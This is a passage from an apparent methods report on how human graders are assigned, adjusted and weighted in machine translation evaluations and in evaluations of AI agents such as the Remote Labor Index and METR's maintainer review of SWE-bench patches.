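The simulated repetitions are also more alike than real ones would be. Each translation has only three grades to draw from, so two simulated evaluations that use one grade per translation on the same documents share about a third of their grades. A repetition with newly hired graders would share none. The simulations are therefore better for comparing ways of organising the work than for predicting how stable each would be in practice.

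### Who grades which translations

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations to graders. In the first, one person graded all the systems' translations of a document. In the second, each person graded equally many translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents. The third had no such constraint, so one person could grade more translations from some systems than from others.

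Giving all translations of a document to the same person produced far more stable rankings than assigning them without constraints, whatever the number of documents. For German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. Balancing the systems without matching the documents also helped a lot, but generally less.

We can see why by treating a translation's score as the sum of four parts: the system's quality, the document's difficulty, the grader's severity, and the grader's reaction to that document, such as a dislike of informal language. Every system translates every document, so difficulty cancels in all three arrangements. Severity cancels if each person grades every system equally often, as in the earlier derivation for balanced grading. The reaction to the document cancels only if the same person grades all its translations. A grader's liking for one system's style doesn't cancel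 in any of the three arrangements.

Random assignment alone won't even out graders' severity in an evaluation of ordinary size. Suppose each system translates 70 documents, a random person grades each translation, and graders' severities have a standard deviation of one point. Differences in severity then give the gap between two systems' average scores a standard error of about 0.17 points. Five of the German systems had average scores within a smaller range than that, from 1.05 to 1.18.

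The results on workload were contradictory. Some grading platforms let people take as many items as they like, so the fastest workers do most of the grading. Riley and colleagues measured the imbalance by normalised entropy:

−Σ over graders of p × log p, divided by log(number of graders),

where p is a grader's share of the work. It is 1 when everyone does the same amount and 0 when one person does everything. For German, equal workloads gave the most stable rankings. For Chinese, very unequal ones did. The most extreme case there had a normalised entropy of 0.38, which corresponds to two of the six people each grading half of the documents.

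Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to the pattern in the agreement figures. If people disagree on single documents but agree over many, one person who grades 90 documents will produce much the same ranking as another who grades the same 90. Splitting the documents among three people gives each fewer, so their disagreements average out less. This explanation relies on the overall tau of 0.85, which may partly reflect the larger number of shared documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, plus training and clear guidelines to reduce disagreement on single documents. They also warn against attributing the contrast to the languages, because the systems, graders and document lengths differed too.

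Unequal workloads also carry a risk that a stability measure can't detect. If two people did all the grading and shared a preference, that preference would recur in every repetition.

### Four treatments of grader differences

An evaluator can also try to correct for the graders after they have finished. Riley and colleagues compared four treatments:

- **No adjustment.** Scores stay as they are.
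- **Equal means.** Each person's scores are multiplied by a constant that gives everyone the same average.
- **Standardised scores.** Each person's average is subtracted from their scores, and the results are divided by the standard deviation of that person's scores.
- **Extra weight for errors found.** After the means have been equalised, each person's scores are multiplied by a number proportional to how many errors they marked.

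Suppose Fay and Gus each grade one document translated by X, Y and Z. Fay gives them 2, 6 and 10 penalty points, based on ten marked errors. Gus gives them 3, 2 and 1, based on six.

| Treatment | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| Equal means | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Standardised scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra weight for errors found | 3.08 | 4.00 | 4.92 |

Fay and Gus rank the systems in opposite orders. Without an adjustment, X wins comfortably because Fay's scores are larger and more spread out. Equalising the graders' mean scores shrinks X's lead, and standardising the scores removes it, because both graders then have the same influence. Giving graders extra weight for the errors they find restores some of Fay's influence.

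Standardising gave the most stable rankings, but the size of the gain depended on how the work had been organised.

| Arrangement | Gain from standardising, English-German | Gain from standardising, English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One person per document, equal workloads | Quite small with many documents, larger with few | Generally modest |
| Very unequal workloads | Clear, but still less stable than equal workloads | Clear, which widened the lead over equal workloads |
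| No constraint on who grades what | Clear, but still less stable than one person per document | Clear, and enough to match one person per document |

Riley and colleagues only weakly recommend standardising scores, because it helps most in evaluations that don't follow their other advice. Standardising subtracts each person's average score and divides by the spread of their scores. If each person has graded all the systems on the same documents, the subtraction takes the same amount off every system, so only the division can change their order, by changing how much each person's documents count. When some people have graded more of one system's work than another's, the subtraction also corrects for how harsh or lenient those people are.

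Equalising the graders' means helped slightly less than standardising when the assignment was unconstrained, and its effect was less consistent elsewhere. Giving more weight to graders who marked more errors brought little benefit, possibly because it mostly undoes the equalising. If all graders have the same workload and the same mix of major and minor errors, each grader's average score is proportional to the number of errors they mark, so multiplying by that number restores the original scores exactly.

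The extra weight is based on the idea that experts often miss real errors but seldom mark false ones, so the person who marks more is probably more careful. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives some support for this. Its highly skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's graders had found, while WMT's graders had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. But someone who highlights more text will cover more of other people's marks whether or not the extra marks are right. People also often disagree about where the errors are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the errors that different people marked in the same translations overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match.

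In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) distrusted one grader who marked far more errors than the others, and excluded every segment that person had judged. This cut their Chinese-English data from 38 documents to 16. Giving extra weight to graders who mark more errors would have given the same person the most influence. A high error count can reflect care or excessive strictness, and the count alone doesn't show which.

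### One grade on many items or several on fewer

With 1,000 grades, an evaluation can cover 1,000 documents once each or 500 documents twice each. Riley and colleagues found that, in both languages, grading each document once was consistently more stable than grading half as many documents twice.

A short derivation shows why we should expect this. Suppose a system's true quality varies between items with variance V, and grades vary independently around an item's true quality with variance G. With N items and K grades on each, the variance of the system's average score is (V + G/K)/N. If the budget is B = N × K grades, then

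variance = (K × V + G) / B.

More grades per item increase the first term and leave the second unchanged, so K = 1 is best no matter how unreliable the graders are. A grade on a new item reduces both the grading error and the error from sampling too few items, while an extra grade on an old item reduces only the grading error.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a related theorem about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Two classifiers answer yes or no, and people label the inputs to provide the answer key. Each label is right more often than not. If the labeling budget is large enough, collecting one label per input is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking a majority vote over several labels on fewer inputs. They conjecture that this is true for every budget, and a numerical search over more than four billion combinations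 of settings found no exception.

They compare how much each option strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Tripling the number of inputs improves the ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Taking a majority of three labels improves it by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of one label. This factor is never more than 1.5.

The theorem is about labelled inputs, but the same trade-off applies when people grade outputs. Suppose 70% of X's outputs and 60% of Y's are good, graders are right 80% of the time, and the budget is 300 grades per system. Y comes out ahead about 7% of the time if 300 outputs get one grade each, and about 12% of the time if 100 outputs are each graded by a majority vote of three. Averaging the three grades instead of voting also gives about 12%.

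Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions, one of which is that new items may be expensive. If each additional item costs as much as c grades, the formula above gives a best K of about √(c × G/V). For example, if an item costs as much as four grades and G is 2.25 times V, three grades per item are best.

Label errors that favour the worse system are another exception. They can reverse the expected order, as in the earlier example of gained and lost tasks, and more inputs would then only make the wrong answer more certain. A majority vote makes the labels on difficult inputs more accurate, but it may need many labels per input. Suppose that in every 100 inputs, only the better classifier is right on 12, where labels are 60% accurate, and only the worse one is right on 8, where labels are 90% accurate. The better classifier is then expected to lead only if each input has at least 23 independent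 labels.

The last exception is an evaluation that needs accurate scores as well as a ranking, because more grades per item clearly help to measure each item. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, estimates in a simulation of graded student messages that the reliability of a message's score rises from 0.69 with one human grader to 0.87 with three. Riley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which crowd workers graded translations, which found that accurate scores required at least 15 grades per item.

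### When ten or more graders help

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite recommendation in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons between two models, based on five data sets of human judgements on subjects such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. One model reproduced the distribution of human answers and the other was a noisier copy. For every data set, 1,000 or fewer grades were enough to tell the models apart on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always included more than ten grades per item.

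They disagree largely because they wanted to measure different things. Dorner and Hardt assume that each input has one correct answer and that the labels are noisy estimates of it. Pandita and colleagues also ask how well a model reproduces the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, neither a single grade nor a majority vote can show that percentage.

That study treated the grades on different items as unrelated, although the same people usually grade many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise with data that identify the graders. The table compares simulations that ignored who gave each grade with simulations that tracked it. It gives the smallest budget that separated the two models, with the number of grades per item in brackets. In the noisier model,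 30% of the answers had random changes.

| Data set | Models compared on | Ignoring who graded | Keeping track of graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | Majority answer | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Chatbot safety | Spread of answers | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxic comments | Majority answer | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxic comments | Spread of answers | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

Accounting for who gave each grade raised the budget for toxic comments by a factor of two to five. If the same few people grade 20 comments, their habits affect all the grades, so they contain less independent information than grades from different people would. Researchers who ignore this will declare some differences significant too early. For the majority answer on toxic comments, one grade per item was still the best choice.

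The chatbot safety data needed 40 grades per item even for the majority answer. Part of the reason may be that each model in the simulation gives as many answers per item as there are human grades (K), so a larger K makes the models' majority answers less random. An evaluation in which people grade one fixed output from each system doesn't get that benefit. The case for single grading therefore still looks strong for ranking translation systems by average quality.

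### What single grading gives up

With one grade per item, nobody can compare two people's judgements of the same output. Standardising can still adjust each person's average and spread if everyone received documents of similar difficulty. The Dawid-Skene model can't estimate error rates, because single grades provide too few independent frequencies. Riley and colleagues needed three grades per translation to show that single grading was enough.

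When each person grades all the systems' translations of a document, an analyst can still make a separate ranking of the systems from each person's grades and look for one that is unlike the others. An unusual ranking might reveal a strong preference for one system, but with about 26 documents per person (181 divided by seven), much of the difference between rankings would be noise.

A small overlap between graders reduces precision only slightly. If two people grade each item in a tenth of the set and the total number of grades stays the same, the evaluation covers 9% fewer items and the margin of error grows by at most 5%. With 1,000 grades and seven graders, about 91 items are shared, and each person grades about 26 of them. This is enough to notice a very strict or very lenient grader, but not to estimate a full confusion matrix. If there are at least three graders and their errors are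 independent, items with two grades can also reveal which grader best separates good outputs from bad. Estimating their error rates requires items with three grades.

Dorner and Hardt suggest first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of graders, and then switching to one label per item.

### Later translation evaluations

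Song and colleagues followed two of the 2024 recommendations by having the same three people grade every system's translation of a document and by standardising the error-based scores. They also tested whether it helps to show graders two translations side by side, which the 2024 data did not include. When two translations contained the same error, graders who saw them separately marked it consistently 27% of the time for Chinese-English and 45% for English-German. Graders who saw them side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. The ranking of the systems was stable in both formats, and the more consistent marking did not change it.

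WMT has moved to a simpler scheme. In its 2025 evaluation of 60 systems, professional graders used MQM for only two language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For the others they used Error Span Annotation, where people mark errors as major or minor, without sorting them by type, and then give a score themselves.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, developed a version of ESA that shows several translations at once. They tested it on English-Japanese translations from ten sources, one of them human. They measured stability as the average tau-b between rankings from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

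| Translations shown at once | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two graders, out of 100 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Showing three translations cut the time by 31%, which would allow graders to cover about 45% more segments in the same time. For the same number of segments, stability rose by only 0.011, and with two or four translations it was slightly lower than with one. The time saved is therefore the better argument for the new format.

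The ranking also depended on how many translations graders saw at once. The human translator ranked fifth of ten when graders saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.82, so 4 of the 45 pairs changed order. Neither ranking is known to be correct. A translation's score also fell very slightly when a stronger one appeared beside it, which is a reason to vary which systems appear together.

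Zouhar and colleagues rank the systems by plain averages and count it as an advantage that this needs no statistical correction. That works if the same graders score every system on the same documents. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to show translations together in this way, but to sample weaker systems less often as results came in. This saves money on systems that clearly cannot win, but the systems no longer all share the same documents and graders. If the later documents are harder, or go to stricter graders, the strong systems that remain will get lower scores than the weak ones that dropped out early. Comparing two systems only on documents where the same person graded both would avoid this.

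The released 2026 grades would allow some checks of the graders. According to *In the Blind* (2026), they cover 48 systems and 102,060 graded items, and 19.2% of segment-system pairs have more than one set of marks.

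## Finished work by AI agents: checking graders against known cases

Judging a finished floor plan or a change to a large program takes much longer than judging a translated sentence, and often needs a specialist. Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, therefore tend to have few graders, who rarely judge the same work. The Remote Labor Index, a test of agents on freelance work, decides each verdict by majority vote. In a study of AI-written code, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead gave graders some work already known to be good and measured how much of it they accepted.

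### Majority votes on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that professionals had completed, such as product animations, floor plans and web games. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave the projects to six agents. Graders compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which graders accept its work.

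Three people graded each project independently, and the majority decided. An appendix describes a procedure for comparing two agents with fewer grades, in which a third person grades only if the first two disagree. For a simple accept-or-reject question, both procedures give the same verdict, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

| Agent | Projects accepted, of 240 | Automation rate | Elo score | Dollars earned |
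|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 | 1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 | 858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 | 1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 | 1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 | 520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 | 210 |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. The Elo scores come mainly from separate comparisons in which graders saw two agents' work side by side, and the last column totals what the professionals charged for the accepted projects. The ranking depends on which measure is used, even before graders are weighted. ChatGPT agent is fifth by projects accepted but third by Elo score, and Grok 4 drops from joint second by projects accepted to fourth by their dollar value.

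### How much room the votes leave

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate. When nearly all work fails, graders can agree this often without being able to recognise good work, so weighting their grades could still change the results. Two people who each accepted 2.9% of deliverables at random would also agree 94.4% of the time (0.971² + 0.029² ≈ 0.944).

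The graders were surely not guessing, since many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. But agreement about obvious failures is little evidence of agreement about the few deliverables that might be acceptable, and those decide the ranking. If the 5.6% of disagreements were all about whether to accept, each paired one acceptance with one rejection, so acceptances from disagreements alone made up about 2.8% of all grades. The final automation rates average only 1.7%. Unless later checks overturned many unanimous acceptances, a second grader would then have agreed with an acceptance less than 40% of the time.

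A weighted vote with positive weights can change a verdict only where the graders are split. When three accept-or-reject votes are split, two of the three pairs of graders disagree, so a 5.6% disagreement rate between pairs of graders implies split votes on 8.4% of projects, or about 20 projects per agent. Neighbouring agents in the table differ by one project or none, so changing a single verdict could create or break a tie.

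Two further checks limit how much the results could realistically change. Mazeika and colleagues manually audited every deliverable that graders had accepted. Two of them also regraded one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work. They conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of deliverables were wrongly rejected. That limit is tight for most purposes, but it would still allow about 14 wrong rejections across 240 projects, more than twice the best agent's total of accepted projects.

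Chance is a bigger problem for this ranking than the graders are. Suppose Manus completed both of the projects that Gemini completed, plus four others. If the two agents were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that one of them completed all four of the projects on which they differed. The evidence is weaker if their completed projects overlap less. The first results therefore can't distinguish even the top agent from the bottom one, however the votes are combined.

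Later agents no longer score near zero. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, or about 38, 20 and 15 projects. Fable's lead of 18 projects over Opus is at least 2.4 standard errors, however much their successes overlap. If each of the two still has about 20 split votes, weighting would have to change nearly half of those 40 or so verdicts, all in Opus's favour, to close the gap. Opus leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which chance or a few changed verdicts could explain.

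The number of split votes may have grown, though. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work improved, because flaws would be harder to spot. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, includes the new agents but still reports the original 94.4% agreement. It gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate.

Grader weighting has more room to change the Elo rankings. When two graders compared the same pair of agents' deliverables, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37% of cases, one grader preferred a deliverable and the other declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are five Elo points apart, which corresponds to a 50.7% chance that Claude wins a comparison. Giving more weight to graders who rarely declare ties could easily reverse the order of two agents this close.

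### Human code as a yardstick

Comparing graders with one another can't detect an error they all share, such as being too strict. One remedy is to include work whose quality is already known.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this with code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI models fix reported problems in open-source software, and automated tests check whether each fix works. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025.

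The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that these projects had already accepted. They knew that some patches were by people, but METR did not tell them which. They accepted only 32 of the 47 human-written patches (68%).

This share measures strictness without comparing the maintainers with each other, which would have been impossible because each patch in the main analysis had one reviewer. METR then expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. So about a third of the apparent gap came from comparing the models with a perfect score that accepted human work didn't reach either.

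The Remote Labor Index shows graders a professional's work as the reference, but doesn't report how often they accept a second professional's version of the same project. If they would accept only 68% of such versions, an agent as good as the professionals would score 68%, not 100%.

### What the division assumes

Suppose a strict grader accepts 68% of known-good human work and 34% of an agent's work, an example METR uses. Dividing gives 0.34/0.68 = 50%, so the grader accepts the agent's work half as often as good human work. That comparison holds however the grader makes decisions, but concluding that half of the agent's work is good requires several assumptions, and the answer changes if any of them fails.

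| Situation | Calculation | Estimated share of good work |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.34 / 0.68 | 50% |
| The grader also accepts 10% of bad work | (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) | 41% |
| The grader accepts only 55% of the agent's good work | 0.34 / 0.55 | 62% |
| Only 90% of the "known-good" work is good, and the grader rejects the rest | 0.34 / (0.68/0.90) | 45% |

Simple division assumes that the grader never accepts bad work. The second row drops that assumption by using both error rates, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction. METR had maintainers review a small set of patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues. For one issue, METR concluded that the tests had rejected a valid patch. If the tests were right and the maintainers were wrong, the maintainers accept about 4% of bad work, and the 50% in the example becomes 47%. They may accept more of the bad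 patches that pass the tests, since the flaws in those are harder to see.

The third row concerns whether graders judge an agent's work as strictly as human work. A maintainer may dislike how AI models write code even when the code is sound, or may recognise a human patch that the project accepted years ago and approve it for that reason. METR acknowledges that its maintainers could have recognised the human patches. If they did, the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

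The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, but its calibration on earlier agents did not hold for two later ones. The center set one threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, against 6.25% for the human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, against 8.33%. Dividing both rates by the same number would not correct them, because the judge's rate was 2.9 times the human rate for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times for Opus. The judge's overall ranking of the agents was still close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but Opus led GPT-5.5 by about two projects in the judge's grades and by five in the human grades.

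Known-good work can also be debatable, because a patch that was acceptable when a project adopted it may not meet the maintainers' current standards. METR asked maintainers to rate how far each patch had progressed towards being acceptable, and about 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80%. The maintainers therefore considered many of the human patches they rejected to be nearly finished. METR repeated its analysis with 80% as the bar and found similar results.

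Finally, 47 patches are too few to measure strictness precisely. The 95% interval for the true acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%, even if the agent's 34% were exact. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. An error in the acceptance rate would shift every model's adjusted score in the same direction, so it would change the gap between AI models and people but not the order of the models.

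### One divisor or several

METR divides all five models' acceptance rates by the same number, 68%, so the adjustment can't change their ranking. The Rogan-Gladen correction also preserves the ranking when it uses the same error rates for every system.

Replacing the tests with people had more effect. The automated tests passed 61 patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizons were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 35 for Opus 4 based on the tests, but 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 for Opus 4 based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but the reversal fits its finding that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker.

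Using a separate divisor for each grader can change the order of the systems. The earlier example of a strict and a lenient panel showed this for graders who grade different systems, but it can also happen when two graders grade both systems equally often. Suppose a strict grader accepts 68% of known-good work and a lenient one accepts 90%.

| System | Strict grader accepts | Lenient grader accepts | Average before adjustment | Average after separate adjustments |
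|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 34% | 45% | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Y | 28% | 52% | 40.0% | 49.5% |

The two graders disagree about which system is better. Dividing by 0.68 and 0.90 multiplies the strict grader's acceptances by 1.47 and the lenient grader's by 1.11, so the strict grader's preference decides the result. This extra influence doesn't depend on accuracy. A careless grader who accepted only 20% of good work, at random, would have every acceptance multiplied by five. When grading is balanced, it is safer to divide both graders' acceptances by the same number unless there is evidence that the strict grader is better at telling good work from bad.

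In METR's study, one person reviewed every Sphinx patch and another reviewed every pytest patch, so each judged all five models. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers at random, so one model's patches could have gone to the stricter reviewer more often. If each model had 20 scikit-learn patches and one reviewer accepted 30 percentage points more than the other, random assignment would add a standard error of about five points to the difference between two models' acceptance rates.

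Separate divisors could correct that imbalance, but METR's sample is too small to estimate them well. If the 47 human patches were divided evenly, each maintainer saw about 12. A maintainer who accepted 8 of 12 could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from 39% to 86%, and two equally strict maintainers would typically differ by 19 points by chance. Measuring one maintainer's rate to within ten points would take about 84 known-good patches, more than the 47 METR had for all four.

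### Qualification tests as a source of weights

A qualification test uses known cases before the grading starts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace human graders. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. In an appendix, they suggest giving each grader a quality score, Q, from a qualification test or from the researchers' own judgement. Agreement with the other graders then becomes

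agreement = (sum of Q over the graders who gave the same grade) / (sum of Q over all the other graders).

They use the scores for this test, not to rank systems, but the same scores could be used to weight graders' votes. Unlike weights inferred from agreement, these weights can give more influence to a grader who is right when most colleagues are wrong.

The formula for turning test results into weights makes a large difference, and Calderon and colleagues don't prescribe one. The simplest option is to weight each grader by their share of correct answers. In the first section's panel, the graders were right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, so the two weak graders would outvote the strong one by 1.2 to 0.9, and the weighted vote would give the same result as a majority vote. This holds for any three graders who each score more than 50%, because even a perfect grader's weight of 1 is smaller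 than the sum of the other two. On the Remote Labor Index, such weights would leave every accept-or-reject verdict unchanged.

Log-odds weights can let one grader overrule two, but setting them requires precise measurements of each grader's accuracy. If two graders are each right 80% of the time, a third should overrule them only if that person is right more than 94% of the time. Someone who answers 19 of 20 test questions correctly scores 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%, so the test can't show whether their accuracy is above the 94% threshold.

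The test also needs enough good work. If it used a random sample of the first six agents' deliverables, a person who rejected everything would be right about 98% of the time. A test with equal amounts of good and bad work would expose that person, and would measure both how often graders accept bad work and how often they reject good work. Mazeika and colleagues trained their graders with videos and written instructions, and revised the instructions until graders agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects. Two graders who rejected everything would pass that check, because they would agree on every project.

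Hiding known cases among ordinary work, as METR's study did, has an advantage over testing graders at the start, because people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. Hidden cases can also show whether a grader becomes stricter over time. In a related check, METR found no sign that its maintainers became harsher or more lenient from seeing the same issue several times with different models' patches.

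When there is no answer key, Calderon and colleagues allow one trusted expert's grades on a subset of items to serve as the standard. Weights based on that subset would measure how closely graders match the expert, including the expert's tastes. For subjective tasks like spotting offensive language, Calderon and colleagues suggest that researchers could give higher scores to more sensitive graders or to members of minority groups. Such weights reflect a decision about whose opinion should count, which researchers can't settle with a qualification test.

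### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't currently test whether weighting graders would change these rankings. Neither the paper by Mazeika and colleagues nor the leaderboard gives the individual grades. Mazeika and colleagues publish the grading platform's code and ten of the 240 projects, but keep the other 230 private so that AI developers can't train on them.

The grades could be released even though privacy is a good reason to withhold the projects. A file listing each grade with codes for the project, agent and grader would reveal nothing useful for training. Other researchers could use it to count the split votes, check whether the same people graded every agent, and compare majority voting with a Dawid-Skene model. The grades from before the audit would be the most useful, because the audit removed some of the disagreements that weighting is meant to resolve.

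METR publishes results by project but not each maintainer's decisions. After adjustment, the gap between the tests' and the maintainers' acceptance rates was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect that person's standards or weaker patches. Each maintainer's acceptance rates for the human patches and for each of the five models, 24 rates in all, would be enough to try a separate divisor for each maintainer. Readers could judge how far to trust the result from the number of patches behind each rate.
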